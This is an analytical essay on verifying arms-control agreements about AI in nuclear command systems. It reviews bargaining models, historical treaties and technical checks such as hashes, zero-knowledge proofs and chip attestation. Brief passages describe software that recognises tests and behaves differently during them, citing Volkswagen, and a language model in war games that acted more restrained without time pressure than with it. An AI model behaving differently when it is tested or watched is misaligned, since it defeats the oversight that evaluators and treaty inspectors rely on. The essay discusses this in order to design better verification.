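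The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, because China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and they resumed only in 2024. A dialogue can survive such a gap, but a similar suspension would close a channel for urgent warnings when the two countries were most likely to misread each other. The Washington–Moscow hotline has been more reliable in crises. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send messages by telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and its operators exchange test messages every hour.

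## Why states resist opening nuclear software to others

A government can describe its nuclear software honestly and still fail to convince its rivals. The best proof would be to let their engineers examine the software, but that would also show them how to fool a warning system. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without helping the other side attack, and for some weapons no arrangement does both.

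### A model of the problem

Two rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing in advance on the balance of power it would produce. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom do this. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that isn't cheating could prove it by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They therefore try to explain why states keep inspectors out.

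In their model, one state (the host) might build a new weapon, and another (the monitor) wants to prevent this. They bargain over a disputed issue, such as territory, in a series of rounds:

1. The monitor offers a division of the disputed issue, or else takes a costly step such as an attack or an arms build-up, which ends the bargaining.
2. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
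3. If the host accepts, it decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. The work costs money and may or may not succeed in that round.
4. Before the next round, the monitor may discover the work. It has a better chance if the host is open, and it never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating.

Without a deal, the host keeps monitors out and arms. Under a deal, it refrains from arming and gets a better share of the disputed issue, until the monitor catches it cheating. The host will comply only if

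δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the host gains by having the weapon instead of being caught, λ is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, and k is what the work costs. The left side is the most the host can lose. S is the total the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future rounds count a little less than the present one.

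Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round lasts a month, the discount factor δ is 0.99 and the disputed issue is worth 100 over all future rounds. A war now would leave the monitor with 60 and the host with 30, and destroy the other 10. With the new weapon, the host could expect 80. If secret work on the weapon reduces the host's payoff by 0.1 a month and has a 3 per cent monthly chance of success, the monitor needs about an 11 per cent chance of detecting it each month to deter the host. If the chance of success rises to 10 per cent, the monitor needs about a 43 per cent chance, so others have to watch a state more closely when it can cheat faster.

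The model assumes that everyone will notice once the host has the weapon, because the host will want to use it in bargaining. A state with a better warning system might never reveal that system. The cheating would then come to light only if others detected it, so monitoring would have to be even closer.

Open monitoring has to satisfy a second condition, which protects the host:

1 + δW + C ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

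W is the monitor's expected payoff from a conflict in which it uses what it has learned. C is the host's expected payoff from shutting the monitors out and arming openly. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the states divide before either can break the deal, and the right side is the total value of the disputed issue. If the alternatives to the deal are worth more than the deal itself, no division can satisfy both states. In the example with faster cheating, a deal is possible only if the monitor's expected payoff from war rises from 60 to no more than about 65. The inspections needed for a 43 per cent chance of detection would rule out a deal if they raised that payoff to 70.

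The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host would open up until cheating became hopeless.

### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races, starting with Iraq's after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The Special Security Office, whose staff had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something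 to hide.

A government might refuse to show others its nuclear software because the software is bad. Britain resisted arms inspections for a similar reason between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft limits would have required inspections, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

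In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In 1987, the two superpowers agreed on narrower inspections that revealed less. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their armed forces' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

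These cases are good evidence that officials worry about what inspectors might learn, but weaker evidence that this worry prevented agreement. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure includes any spending that would have happened anyway. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and probably would not have left him alone even after perfect inspections. The Soviet change of mind suggests that governments sometimes exaggerate the danger, so other states shouldn't automatically believe a defence ministry that calls all its software too sensitive to discuss.

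### Where nuclear AI fits

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is in use everywhere, inspectors who examine it can learn about much more than the deal covers. The paper applies both variables to 24 military technologies.

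| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian use** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and military aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian use** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

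A technology can become harder to limit by agreement as its uses change. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and the superpowers could tell what most of them were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported activities ranging from shipping to precision strikes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

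Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", along with cyber weapons and satellites. They are extrapolating, because their 24 cases exclude technologies that only support weapons, such as communications. Their expectation seems right for two of the systems most likely to matter in NC3. A language model used to brief a president can be the same one that a bank uses. A classifier that detects missile launches works much like one that detects forest fires, and conventional missile defences may also depend on the launch classifier.

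Inspectors of software written only to encode and send launch orders could learn how to prevent a country from retaliating at all. This software has one use and no civilian counterpart, although outsiders would have to get inside the system to see this. That might place it near the production of nuclear material, where states have accepted inspections. But states accepted inspections of fuel plants because the inspectors would learn little about the rest of their armed forces. For launch software, integration is a poor guide to the danger, because the software itself is among the state's most valuable secrets.

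For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they have. In the nuclear case, this approach would suit a ban on cyberattacks against command systems or on threats to automate a launch. It would be useless against automatic launch, because other states would not see a violation until the missiles were launched.

### Why software is harder than missiles

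Software makes almost every term in Coe and Vaynman's conditions less favourable. The monitor has little chance of detecting anything without the host's help, because satellites cannot see what software a command post runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists AI's opacity, rapid change and basis in software among the main difficulties for verification. It also describes a more hopeful argument, that inspectors could manage by focusing on physical things such as chips.

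Software can also be copied, so a state that deletes a forbidden program may still have a copy in another building, whereas cutting up a bomber leaves it with one bomber fewer. The state could also show inspectors a compliant version and run a different one after they leave.

A state could also cheat very quickly. A state that broke a missile treaty needed months or years to build enough missiles to matter, which gave others time to respond. Engineers who have prepared a forbidden software update can install it in minutes, so an inspection a week before a crisis would reveal little about the software running during it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that would verify what AI chips in military systems are doing, and warns that if such a device can only verify, a state could end the verification and break its commitments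 at any moment.

Finally, inspectors would learn things unusually useful to an attacker, who could use a warning model's weights to find decoys that fool it. Even a brief look at the training data could help an attacker, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. The host could retrain the model after the visit, but the inspectors would then no longer know what software the host was running.

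### Why rules tend to come late

Secrecy can also delay negotiations. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) uses secrecy to explain why states mostly limit weapons that at least one of them already has, even though it would be easier to give up something nobody has built. The state that is ahead keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but when every state does this, the leader can't see how quickly the others are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850.

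Canfil's later article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites it for the point that states want to keep their freedom of action while they are still adopting a technology.

By this logic, a leading state will want early limits only if it suspects its lead will be short. An American government that expected China to catch up soon in nuclear AI would have a reason to negotiate now. Trump's promise after the September summit not to slow down suggests his government expects to stay ahead. Pearson reports in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the United States and China both refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Their refusal is consistent with Canfil's argument but hardly proves it, since the Trump administration also objects to international AI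 rules in principle.

### The pledge to stop aiming missiles

States have sometimes avoided the problem by making promises that nobody could check. The closest precedent for nuclear software is a promise about the data in missile computers. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would stop targeting their strategic missiles by 30 May that year.

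In 1994, the United States removed the targeting information from its Trident and Peacekeeper missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The older Minuteman III computers always needed some target, so the air force set them to points in the ocean. Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan". Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) that this was only a gesture. He said that the wartime targets stayed in the missiles' memory and that Moscow could re-aim all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds, with a single order over a computer network. He added that the United States could re-aim its own missiles just as quickly.

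The detargeting agreement was mainly meant to make an accidental launch less dangerous, but the American and Russian measures differed. By Blair's account, an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, while a Russian one would automatically return to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* says the agreement does make accidental nuclear war less likely, although Russia let no outside observers confirm the change. Blair's account is just as hard to confirm, because the agreement made no provision for verification.

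The pledge was easy to make because it required little of either country. Both kept their plans for attacking each other, which is why FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* calls the pledge symbolic. An AI agreement could easily be symbolic too. Two states might promise to keep their warning software disconnected from their launch systems in peacetime, but be able to reconnect it in seconds. Such a promise would still be worth having if it prevented a peacetime accident, but it would offer little protection in a crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous.

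### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

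In 1995, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. *What next for the Ad Hoc Group?* explains that the protocol would have created a system of declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations. After six and a half years, the parties had a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes could save it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks then collapsed.

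The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) closely fits the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Mahley argued that visits would probably miss a weapons programme, because almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do the forbidden work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Chemical weapons were easier to monitor because their main ingredients came from a limited number of recognisable plants. In his government's view, even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information about biological weapons. Mahley also argued that visits could expose American defences against biological attack and companies' trade secrets.

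One of Mahley's objections applies particularly well to software. The draft let a site protect sensitive information during a visit, but he feared that using this right would itself attract suspicion. A state that withheld the weights of its warning model could face the same suspicion, even if it had good reasons.

Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. Mahley seems to have set the standard for monitoring too high. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring that is far from perfect can still deter cheating, as long as the risk of being caught outweighs the benefit. But Mahley also argued that visits would have covered a small, nearly random sample of sites, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat, so the risk to a real violator might have been tiny. Some other delegations were also an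 obstacle, because they wanted to delete the protections for trade secrets and abolish separate export controls.

Only a yearly exchange of information, which began in 1987, remains. Governments report on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the returns, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page makes a return public only if the state agrees. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, identifies low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis. For most of the exchange's history, fewer than half of the parties sent a return in a given year.

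The parties are still trying to improve this. A working group discussed confidence-building and transparency in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not even agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure at their annual meeting that December. The working group's next session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

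Declarations about nuclear AI could have the same problems if states were free to skip them and nobody had the job of reading them. Outsiders can at least compare the biology declarations with scientific publications and public health data, but they would have no such sources for declarations about AI.

### When unchecked rules can work

The Soviet programme shows that a state can sign an unverified ban and ignore it, but such bans can also work. *AI and Arms Control*, a study of earlier attempts to restrain weapons, finds that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far without inspections. Attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed, although everyone could see the violations. How much states want to use a weapon can matter more than others' ability to detect violations.

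In Coe and Vaynman's model, even poor monitoring is enough if a state would gain little by cheating. A promise not to automate nuclear launch might therefore hold without inspections, because most leaders would gain little from a secret automatic system. The main exception is a state that wants one purely as insurance against losing its leaders.

Limits on AI in warning and planning are much less likely to last without verification. A government that suspects its rival of using faster software has a strong reason to install its own, and could do so undetected. The comparison with lasers also fails here, because a laser attack would leave blinded soldiers as evidence.

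The public testing standards that Perry World House mentions might partly help. Each state could test its own systems, and its rivals would know how demanding the tests were without seeing the software, though they would still have to trust the reported results. Commercial tests also cover general faults, such as poor security, much better than they cover the ability to recognise a missile attack.

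## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors could check some promises about nuclear AI without seeing any software, by looking at the keys, cables and people around a system or by watching how it behaves in an exercise. Cryptography and special chips might show that a computer is running the program its owner declared, without revealing the program. None of these methods is likely to work as well for AI as counting has worked for missiles.

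Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. It argues that AI has no such test because researchers cannot yet interpret neural networks well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about data centres, where a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace.

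Physical access would still help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on AI hardware. Of the six for verifying a state's claims, it rates only on-site inspection as ready for use today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that access to buildings can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet.

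### What New START's inspectors did

New START allowed the United States and Russia to conduct 18 inspections each per year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *New START Treaty* explains that ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could count them.

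A state that had put extra warheads on a few missiles could not know which missile the inspectors would pick, and it had little time to remove the extras. The 18 visits could also cover about half of Russia's sites, since there were only about 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification and finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, including New START's. However, there were few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Inspections also depend on the host country's continued consent. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia refused in August 2022 to let them resume, and the treaty expired without another visit.

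An AI agreement could copy New START's quota of inspections, its short notice for them and its rule on covering sensitive equipment. But inspectors could not check compliance by counting, as they do under New START, because they would still have to work out whether the software on a randomly chosen computer breaks the rules.

### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose a state declares 40 AI systems in its nuclear forces, and four of them secretly perform a forbidden function. Inspectors may examine eight systems a year, chosen at random. There are C(40,8), or about 76.9 million, ways to choose eight systems out of 40. In C(36,8) of them, or about 30.3 million, all eight systems are innocent. The chance of choosing at least one violator is therefore

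1 − C(36,8)/C(40,8) ≈ 61%

The inspectors must also recognise the violation when they see it. If they do so only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 35 per cent. (It is slightly more than half of 61 per cent because the sample may contain several violators, which gives the inspectors more than one opportunity.)

| Situation | Inspectors recognise every violation | Inspectors recognise half |
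|---|---|---|
| 8 inspections, 4 violators among 40 declared systems | 61% | 35% |
| 16 inspections, 4 violators | 88% | 60% |
| 18 inspections, 4 violators | 92% | 64% |
| 8 inspections, 1 violator | 20% | 10% |
| Any number of inspections, all violators undeclared | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of visits would help about as much as learning to recognise every violation. Repeating the inspections would also help. If the four violators stayed in place and the inspectors drew a new sample each year, a 35 per cent yearly chance of detection would grow to about 72 per cent over three years.

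That may still be too slow. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring even the slower form of cheating required an 11 per cent chance of detection each month, or about 75 per cent a year. A state that wants automatic retaliation also needs only one forbidden system, which eight inspections would probably miss.

The biggest weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a state can avoid random inspection of a system by leaving it off its list. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments then strengthened the safeguards so that inspectors could more easily follow up tips about undeclared sites.

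### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest in addressing undeclared sites. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party can demand an inspection of any location in another party's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

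To make this right acceptable, negotiators added managed access, which lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms that they choose at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden does not violate the convention. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

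The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules would need major changes for AI. They expressly allow the host to shroud computers and log them off. Chemical inspectors can still find the residues a nerve agent leaves, but in an AI inspection these measures could hide all the evidence. The host also has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to provide access, which is enough time to replace a program. An AI treaty would have to require the host to preserve the computers' contents within about an hour of the request, before any negotiation over what the inspectors could see.

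No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but did not request one. Governments may fear that the accused state will retaliate with its own request, or that an inspection that finds nothing will make a guilty state look innocent. The convention also lets the Executive Council consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. The right to inspect might still have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to measure this.

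Nuclear-armed states would almost certainly refuse to open "any location" to challenge inspections, since that would include their leaders' bunkers. A more realistic rule would allow one or two challenges a year and list the types of site they could cover, such as warning centres and software depots. This rule would leave gaps, but a state that cheated would at least have to keep its forbidden system out of the places where such systems normally run.

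### Keys and cables

A visit could give good evidence that a launch requires human action. In American land-based missile forces, for example, officers must turn keys to launch. Inspectors could choose a launch centre at random and ask the crew to process a dummy order. They would check that nothing happened until the officers turned their keys, and that the circuit was physically open until then. The host could hide the codes, the targets and the contents of every screen.

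A state could defeat this check by building a second circuit that bypasses the keys, perhaps with an electrically operated switch behind a panel. Inspectors would therefore need to trace the wiring as well as watch the officers. They would still learn nothing about how the order came to be sent. A crew that turns its keys whenever a machine signals it to, as the crew of the Soviet Perimeter system might have done, would pass the check.

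On a separate visit, inspectors could check whether warning or planning AI can send signals to the launch systems. The simplest arrangement has no cable between the two networks, so a person must carry any message across. If commanders need some data to pass between them, they can use a one-way link, or data diode. This has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending data back. Launch systems could then report their readiness to a planning network, but the planning software could not send them a command.

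Inspectors could examine both ends of the link to confirm that no return path exists at that point. They would learn something about the network's layout, which the host may dislike, but nothing about the data passing through it. They would also have to search the rest of the room for a hidden second cable or a small radio, either of which would defeat the check.

Malicious software can cross even a real gap between networks. Wehsener and colleagues point to Stuxnet, which reached the controls of Iranian centrifuges even though those controls were not connected to outside networks. Inspecting the cables would therefore show how the host had designed the system, but not that malicious code could never cross the gap.

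To detect tampering between visits, inspectors could put seals on unused sockets and cabinet doors, then check on their return that the seals were intact. The method is well established. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a cabinet, but not what they did inside. Technicians would also need to break some seals for repairs, so the agreement would have to require them to report each case.

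In a war, a host could break the seals and connect its networks within minutes. The check is useful mainly against peacetime accidents and a permanent automatic system at a declared site.

### Exercises and tests

Observers at an exercise could see more of how people and AI work together. The 1986 Stockholm agreement required European states to invite foreign observers to large military exercises. In a nuclear version, the host would feed data from a simulated attack into a warning centre, and the observers would note who looked at the original sensor data, who declared the attack real and when forces went on alert. The host would use fictional countries and simplified screens to conceal its real war plans.

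The most informative exercise would include a false alarm that the AI reports with high confidence. Observers would learn whether officers check the alarm against data from another sensor and feel free to reject it. An exercise could also test the promise to keep a warning path without AI by switching off the AI to see whether the centre can still work.

The obvious way to cheat in an observed exercise is to have officers who normally approve the AI's output without looking at it check it carefully while foreigners are watching. Observers could make this harder by choosing the shift at short notice and adding surprises to the scenario. A rule on minimum deliberation time would be harder to check, because a leader who waits ten minutes in an exercise might wait two in a real crisis. An attacker could also use accurate timings to learn how fast the host can react.

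The parties could test the software on agreed scenarios, without its users. They could prepare a set of recordings that resemble past false alarms, such as the five missiles that Soviet satellites reported in 1983 or the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The host would run its classifier on them in the inspectors' presence, and the inspectors would see only the final label for each recording. The parties should leave out recordings that resemble real attacks, because those results would show a rival which attacks the system misses.

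START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, is a precedent for sharing test data in a usable form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that each side had to hand over almost all the measurements its missiles transmitted during test flights, and any playback equipment and formatting information the other side needed to interpret them. An AI agreement would similarly have to define each label and confidence score. Otherwise, the host could choose its own definition of "possible attack".

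Software can pass a test and behave differently in service. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and regulators took years to discover this. A state could do the same, or it could show inspectors a different program from the one it normally uses. The problem can also arise by accident. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 was much more restrained without a deadline than with one, so a test of a language model that advises commanders should include realistic time pressure.

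A few hundred recordings would also be too few to reveal rare errors, so these tests are better at identifying an obviously unreliable system than at showing that a system is safe.

### The British and Norwegian information barrier

During all of these visits, the host controls what inspectors see. The United Kingdom and Norway spent three years on a related problem, how a state could prove that it was dismantling a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They described the results to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010).

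The two countries built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compared them with those expected from the declared material. A green light meant that the material was there, and a red light meant that there was too little or none. The device then deleted the measurements.

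Inspectors may worry that the host has rigged such a device to show a green light, while the host may worry that it secretly stores its readings. The two countries therefore designed it together and built it from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take apart the one that was removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

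Britain and Norway tried the device in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that reversed their roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that was scrapping its ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A harmless radioactive source stood in for the bomb's core. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and checked their notes. The inspectors mixed glitter into the glue on each seal and photographed the random pattern, which would be very hard for a cheat to copy.

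The device worked in the exercise, but the hosts supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors did not check whether it was genuine. A real host would have the motive and the opportunity to tamper with it.

### Zero-knowledge checks on warheads

An information barrier still briefly records a secret measurement. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check, which is meant to convince inspectors that a claim is true without ever producing such a measurement.

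Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *ZKPs* (2020) explains a version that uses film. The host secretly exposes two films in advance, each with a negative image of the warhead. The inspectors decide at random which film goes behind which object, and a beam of radiation then passes through both objects onto the films. If each object matches the negative behind it, its image and the negative cancel out, leaving two uniformly grey films from which the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

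Suppose one object is a fake and the host has prepared a matching negative for it. The inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of putting that negative behind the genuine warhead instead, in which case the images would not cancel and the difference would show. Each repeat of the test with new negatives halves the host's chance of escaping detection, to about 3 per cent after five rounds and about 0.1 per cent after ten. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) developed the idea into a physical system.

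The check proves only that two objects match. If the reference warhead were a fake, every identical fake would pass. Software checks have the same limit. They could confirm that 20 warning centres run the same program, but not whether that program is allowed.

In principle, a state could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its declared classifier labels the 1983 data as harmless, without revealing the classifier itself. Ansari reports that such proofs are too inefficient to be used for checking the training of large AI models. They may be more practical for a small classifier, which does far fewer calculations. But even a perfect proof would not show that the declared classifier is the one connected to the warning centre's screens.

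### Sealed fingerprints of software

A simpler way to identify a program is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find two files that share a string. A warning model that fills a whole disk would have a hash of perhaps 64 characters.

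Each state could include a fingerprint of each declared system's program in its yearly declaration. The other parties would learn almost nothing from it at first. If a system later caused a false alarm, or an inspector selected it, the state would have to produce the program and show that its fingerprint matched the declared one. A state that had replaced the program after the false alarm would fail this check.

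A rival that suspected the host of using a commercial model that anyone can download could calculate that model's fingerprint and look for a match. To prevent this, the host should add a secret random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and reveal the number only when someone makes the comparison.

Arms control researchers are exploring similar methods for warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) builds on earlier work that includes a "cryptographic escrow". Under this scheme, a state would commit to a full declaration at the start and reveal it in stages as trust grew, without being able to change the parts it had not yet revealed.

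A fingerprint could also help check compliance with the ban on cyberattacks that no person has authorised. Each state would keep a secret log of the targets its officers had approved, and send the other side a fingerprint of the log every day. After a suspicious attack, the accused state could show a neutral expert that a person had approved the target beforehand. A state could cheat by approving every possible target in advance, so each approval in the log would have to name a specific operation and time.

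The method's main weakness is that a state could declare the fingerprint of a compliant program but run a different one. Inspectors could check for this with an information barrier for software. They would choose a computer at random, the host would remove its disk, and a jointly built reader would calculate the fingerprint and show a green light if it matched the declaration. The host might still hide the forbidden program on a second disk or in another computer.

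A state might also change a language model's behaviour without altering the program itself, by changing its instructions or the data and tools it can reach, so the fingerprint should cover these too. Even then, a match would show only that the program is the declared one, not that it obeys the treaty. Engineers would also need to declare a new fingerprint after every security update.

### Why the cryptography needs another look

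Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs of software are reliable only if the mathematics behind them is sound. Formulas for fingerprints have failed before. In 2004 researchers produced two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint under MD5, a formula then in wide use, and in 2017 others did the same with SHA-1. AI could speed up such discoveries. It found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, which is a reason not to assume that today's methods are secure. A state that discovers a new weakness may keep it secret.

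If a state could create two programs with the same fingerprint, it could declare the harmless one and run the other. If it could forge digital signatures, it could make a computer appear to confirm anything. The states most likely to learn early of a new weakness in these methods are also among those that such a treaty would bind.

Negotiators should have independent experts recheck every cryptographic method before they adopt it. They could require two fingerprints from formulas with different designs, so that one discovery would be less likely to break both. They could also have a copy of each program kept on a disk in the host's vault, under seals from both sides. Inspectors could then use a jointly built reader to compare the copy with the running program, character by character. This is slower and clumsier than comparing fingerprints, but it does not depend on unproved mathematics.

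### Chips that report what they run

Some chips can report which program a computer has loaded, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. An inspector sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so the host cannot reuse an old one. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the declaration, the inspector knows what the computer loaded without seeing the program.

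Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data in shared data centres, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip supports it. According to Ansari, current versions of attestation do not work across many chips at once, which is a serious problem for checking the training of a large model. This limitation matters much less for a radar classifier that runs on a single chip.

The bigger difficulty is that a nuclear-armed state would have the chip in its own building, with all the time and equipment it needed to attack the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's protected computing areas, in one case by manipulating the processor's voltage to cause errors they could exploit. Ansari concludes that attestation able to resist a state still needs research. Some of the cryptography is also built into the chip, so if someone broke it, the state would have to replace the hardware.

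*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that would enforce a rule such as keeping a human in the loop. It calls this use in military systems speculative. One open question is how to stop a state from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins.

The same work suggests that rival blocs could build the protective casings for each other's chips, so that each would have a reason to make them hard to open. This is a clever solution for a commercial data centre, but generals are unlikely to accept an enemy-made component in a nuclear command post, where a hidden switch could disable their country's deterrent. Wehsener and colleagues note that many American command systems are still analogue, so much of the older equipment could not use attestation anyway.

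### Methods that need a large data centre

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements is about the training and mass use of the most powerful models, rather than AI in nuclear weapons systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could provide separate evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The plan covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

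Software in nuclear forces can be far smaller than a language model such as BLOOM. Training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A finished classifier running on a single chip may need less power than a kettle.

| Method | What it relies on | Why it fails for a small model on a closed military network |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and heat images | Large, steady consumption | The model's use disappears among the building's lights and cooling |
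| Cloud companies' records | An outside company that rents out the computers | The armed forces own the computers and control the records |
| Accounting for all computing time | A forbidden task that uses a large share of the total | The task fits within the margin of error |
| Registers of advanced chips | Scarce, specialised hardware | Ordinary processors may be enough |
| Tracking chips by their response times | A connection to outside servers | The network has none, and the location may be secret |
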